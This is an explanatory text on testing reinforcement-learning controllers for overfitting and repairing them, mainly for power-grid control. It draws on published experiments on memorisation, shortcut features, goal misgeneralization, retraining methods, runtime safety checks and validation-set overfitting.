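Brute, the Atari program described earlier, is designed to memorise actions. It stores every history it has tried as a branch of a tree, follows the best branch so far, and occasionally acts at random to look for a better one.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared Brute with DQN, which learns from the screen. It tested each algorithm with and without sticky actions, which repeated the previous action 25% of the time.

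| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix, where it had easily beaten DQN. DQN never lost more than 11%. Each agent played under the same condition it had learned in, so the table compares learning methods and doesn't show how a trained policy reacts to a sudden disturbance.

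Changing only the starting state is a weaker check, because everything after the start is still deterministic. A single memorised action sequence will usually fail from a new start, but a program like Brute can learn a separate sequence for each start it practises from.

A policy that has only memorised a sequence will do no better than a recording of its own actions, but repetition alone doesn't explain a failure. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) examined a robot agent that works from a fixed memory of earlier episodes. In 41 of its 93 test failures, at least a quarter of the points it moved to were within a centimetre of a stored coordinate. But when the task was tightening a nut, the agent reused stored coordinates for more than half of its movements in each of its six failures and 14 successes. A tester should therefore count repetition in successful runs too.

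### Reliance on incidental features

A policy may base its actions on something that merely accompanies the right action in training. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) gives the condition for this. If u stands for the features that matter to the task and v for those that don't, a shortcut is possible when the two are not independent in the training data:

$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

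On the grid, if every windy training week is in winter, a policy can use the date as a substitute for the wind.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 others. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, which change as the character progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the full training reward of 5,000.

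The researchers then covered the scoreboard during training. Average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while the standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard therefore caused some of the poor test performance, but probably not most of it, because test rewards were still far below 5,000. This comparison is rough because test runs began at various points in the levels. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character advances.

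To isolate the problem, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only the observation changes:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here s is the true state, f(s) is the part of the observation that depends on the state in the same way in every level, $g_\theta(s)$ is a part that differs from level to level, and h combines them. The physics and rewards are the same in every level, so a harder task can't explain a drop in performance on new levels.

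They also showed agents only the $g_\theta$ part, so the agents could succeed only by memorising each level. In one such task, a small convolutional network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A deeper network could memorise two but not five, and an even larger version of it couldn't memorise two. A bigger network is therefore not always more prone to this kind of overfitting.

### Habits that hold only along the usual path

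A policy's own behaviour can also create misleading patterns, even when the training scenarios are perfectly balanced. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a small maze.

The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only once, so early in training it has to remember the colour. After some training, it always takes the upper path when the signal is green and the lower path when it is purple. It can then tell the colour from its location, so it can forget the signal and still choose the right goal.

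The shortcut works only while the agent keeps choosing its path this way. If both colours are equally common,

$$P^\pi(\text{green} \mid \text{upper path}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{green} \mid do(\text{upper path})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first probability applies when the trained policy π takes the agent to the upper path. The *do* in the second means someone places the agent there regardless of the signal.

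For the test, the researchers added a patch of ice that makes the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that ends up on the upper path has now always seen purple, so if it relies on location, it walks to the wrong goal every time, whereas guessing would be right half the time.

Agents trained with PPO improved in both mazes at first, but their scores in the icy maze fell once they settled on fixed paths. DQN did well in both mazes when it trained on its last 100,000 steps, which included experience from many earlier policies. When it trained on only the last 10,000, it settled on fixed paths as PPO had. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, but random noise was not enough in another maze where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

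Giving the agent the missing information doesn't necessarily help. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a later version of the key task in which the agent can see whether it is holding the key. The agent can still learn to rely on its location, because in training it always has the key by the time it nears the door. An agent that has learned this tries to open the door without the key if it starts next to the door.

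Suau found that agents avoided such habits when they learned from the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the average in that state. Learning from advantages gives more weight to unusual situations. But PPO normally uses advantages and still failed in the earlier mazes, so using them doesn't fully prevent such habits. Suau also found that batch size and the way a program rescales advantages can change what the agent learns.

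A grid controller could develop a similar problem. Suppose it always splits substation A before substation B. Whenever B is split in training, A is split too, so the network can learn to ignore whether A is split. If an attack then prevents the split at A, the controller may act as though it had happened. The problem would not show up in the training weeks, but a tester could reproduce it in one of those weeks by blocking the split at A.

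### States the policy has not practised in

A training run covers only a tiny part of what can happen on a grid. A small mistake can take the policy into a state unlike those it trained on, where its next action is more likely to be wrong and take it even further from them.

A week has 2,016 steps, so a policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step will make at least one in about 18% of weeks. These mistakes may do no harm if the policy learned in training how to recover from them, but it may not have learned this if it rarely made them.

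*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports a failure in a planning puzzle where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts. Some moves lead to dead ends from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Policies trained on small puzzles failed on those with more spanners or nuts, even though their inputs contained enough information to recognise a dead end. When the researchers trained a new policy using an exact calculation over all states instead of estimates from sampled experience, it solved every test puzzle. This suggests that the original training had sampled too few dead ends. The exact calculation is only practical for small puzzles.

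Failures of this kind often build up gradually. A tester can measure how far each state in a failed run is from the nearest training state, and compare these distances with those in runs that the policy survived. A steady drift away from familiar states before the first serious overload suggests accumulating errors, while a sudden bad action in an ordinary state suggests a misleading feature or a habit. The result depends on the distance measure, because two grids can have nearly identical flows but different lines available.

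A policy can encounter unfamiliar states even when the grid itself hasn't changed. Wibowo and colleagues make this distinction for policies trained on recorded data, which may choose actions that the recordings barely cover even though the environment works as before.

### A capable policy with the wrong goal

A policy can also fail by acting skilfully towards the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

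The success rate can hide a policy's failure to pursue the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that showed how often an agent would get the coin in passing. Better avoidance of hazards could explain the difference.

To find out what goal an agent is pursuing, a tester needs scenarios in which different goals require different actions. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which rules out the wall as its goal. PPO's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

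They also used a small grid to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They calculated how likely each path was to come from an agent seeking some goal rather than from an arbitrary set of reactions. The probability of goal-seeking was 99.99% for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that repeated a memorised route and got stuck. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

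*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that good training performance can't rule out a wrong goal if few training levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that fails all of these levels loses at most 0.01 on average, which is easy to miss. If 90% of levels in deployment distinguish the goals and the policy loses 0.5 on each, its average loss is 0.45.

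The theorem shows only that such a policy can exist, and a little variety in training is sometimes enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents did much better when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze, where a mouse looks for cheese, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

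A policy controlling a power grid might learn to minimise the average load on the lines because this nearly always prevents blackouts. Testers could check for this with a week in which saving a critical line means loading several others more heavily. If the policy skilfully lowers the average load but loses the critical line, it has probably learned the wrong goal.

### How too few scenarios hide part of the task

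A policy can be optimal in its training scenarios and still be a poor choice for new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn every training zoo's map perfectly, so reading the map is the better strategy during training. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads the map more than 5% of the time.

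The map always shows where the otters are, so in principle the task is fully observed. But the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read a new one, and several ways of reading them fit all its training zoos. Part of the situation is therefore hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues treat each environment M that is consistent with the training data D as a possibility, and show that the expected score on a new test is

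$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

provided that the assumed probabilities are right. The best policy for this average may be one that gathers information or hedges, even if another policy scores higher in every training scenario.

The following example adapts the payoffs from one of their proofs. A policy trains on two weeks, each with ten similar overloads. For each overload, it can do nothing for 0 points, or use switch A or switch B. In the first week, A gains 1 point and B loses 2; in the second, the payoffs are swapped. The demand at midnight determines which switch works. Two weeks are too few for the policy to learn this rule, but enough for it to memorise the two midnight values and the right switch for each.

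In a new week, the midnight value is unfamiliar, and the policy's choice is no better than a coin toss.

| Policy | Average in the two training weeks | Expected score in a new week |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a switch from the midnight demand | 10 | −5 |
| Never switch | 0 | 0 |
| Try A once, and change to B if it fails | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first policy is the best possible in training but the worst in a new week, where it scores 10 half the time and −20 the other half. More training on the same two weeks would only reinforce that policy. The third policy loses 1.5 points on average in training because it sometimes uses a turn to find out what the first policy has memorised.

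The third policy needs memory, and it must be able to recover from its mistakes. On a real grid, one wrong switching action may start a cascading failure. L2RPN controllers can reduce this risk by simulating an action before taking it, although their forecasts cover only the near future.

Ghosh and colleagues observed the problem in an experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent had up to 20 guesses to name the item in each picture and lost a point for each wrong one. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN agent that guessed wrongly on a new picture kept repeating the same wrong answer. If two agents had perfect training scores and their first guesses were right on 90% of new pictures, one that repeated its wrong answers would lose an average of 2 points per picture. One that eliminated each wrong label would make at most nine wrong guesses among the ten labels, so it would lose an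 average of no more than 0.9.

They also trained PPO on 50 levels of a maze game. The policy's test score fell during training and ended below that of the initial random policy. Ordinary memorisation could also cause this decline, so the clothing experiment is clearer evidence for their argument.

A grid controller that keeps repeating a switch after seeing it fail to relieve an overload may have this problem. A tester can also train several policies on different random samples of the training weeks. If they all do well in training but choose different actions in the failed week, the training data probably don't determine the right action there. Fixing this would require more varied training weeks or a policy that can adapt during the run.

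### Agents that plan with a learned model

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state and reward for each possible action, and use it to plan or to practise. Recent experiments suggest that, contrary to expectation, the rules the model learns often don't carry over to new scenarios.

In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two such agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a simulated building, then measured how well they predicted single steps in three other rooms with the same rules of movement. When the agents observed their coordinates and direction, prediction errors rose in the new rooms, especially at coordinates far outside the training range. The errors were much more stable when the agents instead observed the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side.

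The rooms differed in both position and layout, so the researchers tested each difference separately. They first moved the original room 26 or 39 squares sideways without changing anything inside it. The coordinate-based predictions still got worse, so unfamiliar coordinates alone were enough to cause errors. They then kept the room in place and rearranged the obstacles. Some errors were unavoidable in that test, because coordinates don't reveal where a new obstacle is. The study measured only predictions, not how often the agents would have failed a task.

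An incidental feature can do more damage when the agent has a world model. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward depended on one variable, while a second variable was only correlated with it during training. When the researchers removed this correlation, an agent without a model did worse, and an agent with a model failed far more severely in the most extreme test. The spurious correlation affected both the second agent's policy and its predicted rewards, and the errors accumulated when it planned several steps ahead.

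A tester can check whether the world model caused a failure by replacing it with the real simulator and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. If the failure disappears, the model's predictions were the problem. L2RPN controllers that check actions in Grid2Op already use the real simulator, so their predictions are wrong mainly when the forecasts are wrong.

### Running the tests in order

The first four tests below need only the finished controller, so it makes sense to try them before training anything new.

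1. **Replay the actions blindly.** The tester records the policy's actions in a training week that it survives. The tester then runs the same week with new environment seeds, using the recording in some runs and the policy in others. If the policy survives attacks that defeat the recording, it is responding to what it observes. If they do equally well, the policy may have memorised its actions, or the week may be too easy to tell. The do-nothing baseline helps to check the second possibility.

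2. **Change the start.** The tester begins a training week from a workable topology that the policy never chooses, or lets a reference controller run the first two days before handing over. The reference should also finish the week, to show that the starting point is survivable. A failure suggests either a habit or a lack of practice. Earlier saved versions of the policy can help to separate these. If one of them copes with the same start, the policy has probably developed a habit since then, as the agents did in the maze with the ice. If none copes, lack of practice is more likely.

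3. **Mask or swap features.** *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pole-balancing test that replaces eight irrelevant inputs with noise. A drop in performance shows that the agent was using them or that the strange values upset it. Swapping in real values from another week avoids most of this ambiguity. On the grid, the tester could give the policy a July date in a January week and leave the demand and line flows unchanged. If two features carry the same information, such as the date and the temperature, the tester should also swap them together, because the policy may switch to one when the other is wrong.

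4. **Vary one component at a time.** Starting from a week that the policy survives, the tester changes only the demand, then only the line limits, and so on through the list of components that can shift. The tester then works in the other direction, starting from the failed week and restoring one component at a time. The two directions can disagree. If the policy fails only when strong wind and a line outage occur together, neither change causes a failure alone, but removing either one prevents it. The cause is then the combination. To test for a wrong goal, the tester should choose a change that makes the suspected goal and the intended one require different actions.

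5. **Compare with a policy trained on the failed scenarios.** The tester divides the failed weeks into two groups and trains a new policy on the original weeks plus one of the groups. If it survives in both groups, the weeks were manageable and the original training lacked something they contain. If it survives only in the weeks it trained on, it has probably memorised them. If it fails in both, the weeks may be too hard, the observations may lack necessary information, or the training method may be inadequate.

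Changing the training data can give strong evidence of why a policy failed. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf sideways, or upwards if another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls were associated with a white background. When tested with a white background, the robot often pulled sideways even when this made the top book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. After the researchers identified the demonstrations that had led to these failures and rebalanced the training set, success rose to 84%.

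### When test results can't identify the cause

The researchers in the experiments above usually knew what they had changed, but a tester looking at failures from a real grid has to infer the change from the data. Wibowo and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

Several causes can fit the same results. Suppose a test set contains only windy winter weeks and calm summer weeks, and a policy fails in every winter week but in no summer week. The policy may be misusing the date, or it may never have learned to handle wind. Testing it on more weeks of these two kinds would make the failure rate more precise but wouldn't separate the explanations. A single windy summer week would be more useful because it would test how the policy handles wind without a winter date.

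Tests can also rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of. The permeable wall test ruled out one possible goal for the CoinRun agent, but Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might fit its behaviour in their experiments. Sometimes the right behaviour is undefined. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This shows a preference for colour over shape, but it doesn't show that the agent made a mistake, because nothing in its training established which of the two mattered.

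Even the reason for a success can be unclear. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* describes a robot that had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven training successes, the simulator registered success while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place. The camera images didn't show whether the adjustments had mattered, but the agent's memory still included advice to make them. The agent then succeeded in only five of 20 test episodes. Its failures rarely repeated stored movements, so checking only for memorised actions would not have revealed that this advice might have caused them.

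Examining the network can also help explain a failure. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites studies of robot policies that found internal features associated with memorised movements. Mesbah and Wu trained a simple classifier to read an agent's direction from TD-MPC's internal state in one room, but the classifier didn't always work in other rooms. This suggests that the agent represents the same direction differently in different rooms. A network can contain information that it doesn't use, however, so the tester still has to alter that information and see whether the policy's actions change.

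## Retraining the policy and testing it again

The right repair depends on why the policy failed. A policy that was never trained in high wind needs training on windy weeks, while one that relies on the date may do better if the date is removed from its inputs. Any repair can damage behaviour that used to work, so the new controller needs as much testing as the old one.

### Changing the training scenarios

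The most direct way to reduce overfitting is to add more varied scenarios to the training set. In the game and driving experiments described earlier, held-out performance rose as researchers added levels or scenes. This mainly requires more computation if a simulator can generate new scenarios, and more data collection if it can't.

When data are scarce, engineers can alter the scenarios they have. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes a controller for a local distribution network with only 15 load profiles, of which ten were for training, two for evaluation and three for testing. The researchers varied the loads at random between 80% and 120% of their original values. This exposes the policy to many levels of demand, but an altered profile still peaks at about the same time as the original. The 50 test episodes come from only three profiles, so they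 are far from independent.

Randomised dynamics, often called domain randomisation, changes the physical settings at the start of each training run. If μ stands for those settings and p(μ) for the range of values, training looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p(\mu)}\left[J(\pi, \mu)\right]$$

On the grid, μ could include line limits, forecast errors and measurement delays. The drawback is that the policy becomes more cautious. If a line's true limit may be 10% above or below its stated limit and the policy can't tell which, a safe policy has to treat it as 10% below. It will then switch lines and redispatch plants more often than necessary.

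Engineers can also train on failed scenarios more often, by giving each scenario i a weight $w_i$ and choosing it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a policy fails 20 of its 200 training weeks. Giving those weeks a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1 raises the failed weeks' share of training from 10% to 36%. The other weeks still need some weight, or the policy may lose existing skills. Impossible weeks should have none, since they use up training time and the policy learns little from them. The failed weeks must also come from the training set, because a held-out week used in training can no longer serve as a held-out test.

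In *MARL2GRID-TR*, a benchmark for power grids with one or several learning agents, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to adjust power production. They used only February data, to expose the agents to more challenging conditions. On two years of test data, a single PPO agent survived for 67% of the episode on average, compared with 29% for the do-nothing baseline and 34% for a rule that reconnects lines. What the agent learned from February was evidently useful in other months too. But the researchers didn't train a comparison agent on data from every month, so the result doesn't show that training only on February was better than training on the whole year.

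A curriculum starts with easy conditions and makes them harder in stages. Van der Sar and colleagues first trained agents with overloaded lines left connected, then with lenient limits, and finally with the normal rules. The agents did well at first, but their survival times fell when the normal rules began. Agents trained with the curriculum completed 81.6% of held-out episodes, compared with 78.6% for ordinary training, but the researchers did not consider the difference significant. The curriculum more clearly reduced training time, by 15% to 20%.

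### Training against an opponent

In fixed scenarios, demand and planned outages are the same every time. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues describe opponents, which cut lines without warning, as a way to add variety. The 2020 competition agents differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish how much this helps.

Van der Sar and colleagues made a more direct comparison on a 14-substation grid. They trained PPO agents with and without an opponent, using five seeds for each, and tested both kinds on held-out 28-day episodes.

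| | Ordinary training | Opponent training | Greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent in the test: episodes completed | 78.6% | 35.4% | 100% |
| No opponent in the test: steps survived | 87.3% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Opponent in the test: episodes completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opponent in the test: steps survived | 4.69% | 5.74% | 9.03% |

Opponent training cut the completion rate in ordinary conditions by more than half. Under attack, the agents lasted about seven hours longer but still never completed an episode. The researchers concluded from the training curve that the opponent-trained agent "does not learn effectively". They extended its training to 500,000 interactions, but it stopped improving after about 100,000.

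The opponent may have been too strong. Even the greedy agent, which completed every episode when there were no attacks, lasted only two and a half days under attack. If most training episodes end that early, the policy gets little practice with later states and little evidence of which actions helped. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with a more balanced opponent.

The training settings differed as well. The opponent-trained agents made 15 passes over each batch of experience instead of five, and received a small bonus for varying their actions. Agents trained with these settings but without an opponent completed 70.8% of episodes, so the settings may explain about 8 of the 43 percentage points between the two kinds of agent. The threshold for acting mattered more, and raising it avoided part of the damage. The opponent-trained agents completed 68% of ordinary episodes when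 they acted only once a line reached 99% of its limit, instead of 95%.

These results also show a weakness in the calculation suggested earlier for isolating an opponent's effect. When the opponent appeared, survival fell by 82.6 percentage points for the ordinary agents and 52.2 for the opponent-trained agents. Almost all of this 30-point difference arises because the opponent-trained agents had lower survival to begin with, so it is weak evidence in favour of opponent training. A tester should report all four averages as well as the difference between the two drops.

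A repair can also exploit the rules of a particular opponent. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a 2026 successor to the L2RPN competitions, held on a 118-substation grid. The opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever loading allows. In 764 test runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706.

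The researchers say that the benefit depends on this rule, and that a different attacker could exploit the missing lines. A storm, for example, could still strike when a line was already out. Testing on new weeks with the same opponent can't reveal this problem, so a tester should keep at least one kind of opponent out of training and tuning.

### Regularisation and simpler inputs

Regularisation makes it harder for a network to fit the details of particular scenarios. One common form, weight decay, adds a penalty for large weights θ to the quantity that training minimises:

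$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

If λ is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the network can't learn the task. Dropout instead switches off random parts of the network during training. In CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found that both methods narrowed the gap for agents trained on 500 levels.

Removing inputs has a similar purpose, because a policy can't memorise details it never receives. Van der Sar and colleagues gave one set of agents only the loading of each line, leaving out demand, generation and the grid's topology. These agents completed 92.8% of held-out episodes, compared with 78.6% for agents with the standard inputs.

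That looks like a cheap and effective repair, but the result reversed when the researchers used the other training settings.

| | First settings | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inputs and 133 actions | 78.6% | 70.8% |
| Line loadings only | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| 73 actions instead of 133 | 53.6% | 86.6% |

Cutting the list of actions greatly hurt performance with the first settings but helped with the others, so a team that tried each repair once could easily adopt the wrong one. Tuning the settings separately for each repair would be fairer, but it multiplies the amount of training and gives the team more chances to overfit the validation set.

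### Checking actions before they take effect

A runtime check screens the policy's actions without retraining the policy. The simplest kind simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed a limit. This requires a reliable simulator or forecast and enough time to use it.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a check on the 14-substation grid after forced line outages. If the simulation predicted that an action would leave a line above 98% of its limit, the controller did nothing instead. An ordinary PPO policy lasted an average of 50 steps without the check and 158 with it. A version that also divided control into two levels lasted 200 steps.

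Those 200 steps were the maximum and cover less than 17 hours, and each average is over only 20 episodes. On a larger grid, the ordinary policy also reached the maximum without a check, so that test could not show any benefit. The check also didn't prevent overloads, because doing nothing can be unsafe too. With the check added to the ordinary policy, the busiest line still reached an average peak of 114% of its limit.

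Simulating every possible action gives better choices but takes longer. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests without an opponent, the greedy agent needed about 370 milliseconds per decision and PPO about 2. Even 370 milliseconds is short compared with a five-minute step, but the number of actions grows rapidly with the size of the grid.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, use a neural network to predict the highest line loading after each action. On a 118-substation grid, they keep the 512 actions with the lowest predictions out of about 73,000. They then adjust the policy's preference $\ell(a)$ for each remaining action:

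$$\tilde\ell(a) = \ell(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\widehat{\text{Risk}}(a)$$

where $\widehat{\text{Risk}}(a)$ is the predicted loading and β/τ sets how strongly it counts. On five unseen weeks, average survival rose from 113 steps with ordinary PPO to 435, while decision time rose from 18 to 32 milliseconds. A specialised controller built for that grid lasted 718 steps and took 81 milliseconds. With five weeks the averages are rough, and even 435 steps is only a day and a half. This repair also involves retraining, because Dogoulis and Cordy trained the policy with the screen in place.

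Adding safety limits to training can make policies fail sooner. In another *MARL2GRID-TR* experiment, a group of agents controlled the topology of a 14-substation grid and survived for 79% of the episode on average. The researchers then used a training method that penalises violations and raises the penalty while violations remain too frequent. Average survival fell to 19% with limits on unserved demand and grid splits, and to 4% with limits on overloads. One possible reason is that violations add up over a run, so a run that ends early has less time to exceed the limit.

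### How repeated testing overfits the validation set

A team can overfit to its validation weeks without ever training on them. Each time it tries several versions of the policy and keeps the one with the best validation score, it favours versions that happen to suit those weeks.

Suppose a team tries k versions that are all equally good. If the validation scores differ between versions by random errors with standard deviation s, the best score will exceed the true average by about

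$$\text{bias} = s \times m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. In the earlier simple model, a controller's average over 24 weeks had a standard error of about 8 points. If the versions' weekly scores have a correlation of 0.75, the part of this error specific to each version has a standard deviation of about 4 points.

| Versions tried | Bias with 24 weeks | Bias with 208 weeks |
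|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 13 points | 4 points |

In practice, versions usually differ only slightly, so their errors are more alike and the bias is smaller. But designers who see results for each week can overfit much faster than this table suggests. Suppose five versions each complete a random half of the validation weeks. A designer could write a rule that recognises each week by its date and switches to a version that completed it. The combined controller would complete about 97% of the validation weeks but still only half of new weeks.

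The "Rainbow" agent of van der Sar and colleagues is a milder example. They chose its parts using results on the validation scenarios, then reported its completion rate of 94.0% on the same scenarios. These were about 100 of the 1,004 scenarios that *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* lists for this grid. The improvement from 78.6% is too large to come from selection alone. But when the researchers put the standard inputs back, the completion rate rose to 97.8%. Picking that version would be one more choice based on the same scenarios, and only a test on new scenarios could show whether it is better.

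### The three phases of the 2020 competition

The L2RPN organisers expected entrants to overfit and designed the 2020 competition to limit the effects. According to Marot and colleagues, the competition had three phases.

In the warm-up phase, entrants asked questions and tried out the submission system, while the organisers improved the simulator and adjusted the difficulty of the validation weeks. The organisers then froze the test environment. In the feedback phase, entrants submitted controllers as they developed them and received a score and the survival time for each validation week. In the final phase, the organisers automatically ran the controllers on 24 hidden weeks, which they had chosen by the same method and from the same distribution as the validation weeks.

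Entrants made more than 2,700 submissions in the feedback phase, compared with 200 to 300 in the whole 2019 competition. With 64 teams on the leaderboard, that is about 42 per team, which gave them plenty of opportunity to overfit. The best teams still kept their order and similar scores on the hidden weeks, so the improvements in their designs evidently carried over.

The exception was UN_aiGridOp, which lost 10 points. It had won the prize round for entrants who made their code public, and Marot and colleagues mention that the best entries in that round combined parts of other public entries. Entrants had reason to copy parts that did well on the same 24 weeks, so selection may have happened across teams as well as within them.

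The organisers attributed the drop to overfitting, which is the most likely explanation for a team that had just won on the validation weeks, but luck could also have played a part. In the simple model above, about one team in 24 would fall by 10 points or more relative to the others by chance alone. Testing on the hidden weeks was useful in either case, because the validation score overstated how well this controller would do on new weeks.

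The 2026 competition had a similar final phase, with much larger sets of 208 weeks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the validation weeks. The controller they chose scored 72.93 on the validation weeks and 64.39 on the hidden ones, but it completed 189 of the hidden weeks, compared with 184 of the validation weeks. Overfitting would normally reduce completions too, so the hidden weeks may have differed in a way that affected the scores. The researchers have not identified the cause.

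### Limiting what each test reveals

Organisers can slow overfitting by giving designers less information. They can cap the number of submissions, round the scores or report only the average. But designers need results for individual weeks to diagnose failures. A team can meet both needs with two validation sets: an open one with full results for diagnosis and a closed one that returns only an average.

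The Ladder, a scoring method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed for machine-learning competitions in 2015, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the step is 3 points and the team's best score is 45. If a new version scores 46.5, the team still sees 45. If the next scores 49.2, the team sees 48, the nearest multiple of 3. Designers therefore can't build up a high score from many small, lucky gains.

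The theoretical bound on the error in the best displayed score grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it also shrinks slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the test set's size. The cube root of 24 is less than 3, so the guarantee is weak for a test of 24 weeks.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in the same year, compares a controller's average on an open set with its average on a closed one. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the designers see only the open-set average. Otherwise, they see the closed-set average with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The method also adds noise to the threshold so that designers can't work out its exact value.

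For a learned controller, the open set should contain weeks that the policy has not trained on. If it contains training weeks, the generalisation gap may exceed the threshold on almost every query, which would quickly exhaust the budget. The noise must also be large enough to hide the effect of any single week. With 24 weeks scored from 0 to 100, one week can change the average by about 4 points, and noise of that size would hide many real improvements. With 2,000 weeks, one week can change it by 0.05 points.

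If a simulator can generate new weeks, a fresh test set is usually simpler. The team generates the weeks after finishing the design, uses them once and then adds them to the validation set. Because the new weeks may be easier or harder than the old ones, the tester should run the previous controller on them too.

### Testing the repaired controller

Before retraining, the team should save the old controller and write down what result would justify replacing it. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose whichever measure favours the new controller.

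The old failures then become regression tests, which in software engineering check whether a known fault has returned. The tester runs both controllers on each failed week with several new environment seeds, since some of the old failures may have been bad luck. The tester reports results separately for any failed weeks that were added to the new training set, since the retrained controller may have memorised them. Passing every regression test shows that the repair works on known failures, but it is little evidence of how often the controller will fail in other weeks.

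The tester also needs to run the weeks that the old controller completed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues show how much an average can hide. They removed one component of their controller at a time and ran each version on the same 764 scenarios with the same seeds. Read in reverse, their results show the effect of adding each component.

| Component added | Extra scenarios completed | Earlier successes lost | p-value |
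|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser for production changes | 43 | 19 | 0.003 |
| Preparation for planned outages | 23 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Check that looks 40 minutes ahead | 34 | 16 | 0.015 |
| Rule that keeps room to reduce generation | 34 | 25 | 0.30 |

The first three components clearly helped overall, but each also led to blackouts in some weeks that the controller had previously completed. The last component may have had no real effect. Some losses are due to chance, because a different action can change which attacks take place. The tester can estimate how many by running the old controller again with new seeds. If it has a 95% probability of completing each of 100 weeks it completed before, it will lose about five of them even though its design hasn't changed. If the new controller loses more than that, or loses several weeks with similar conditions, the tester has reason to check whether the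 changes made it worse in some situations.

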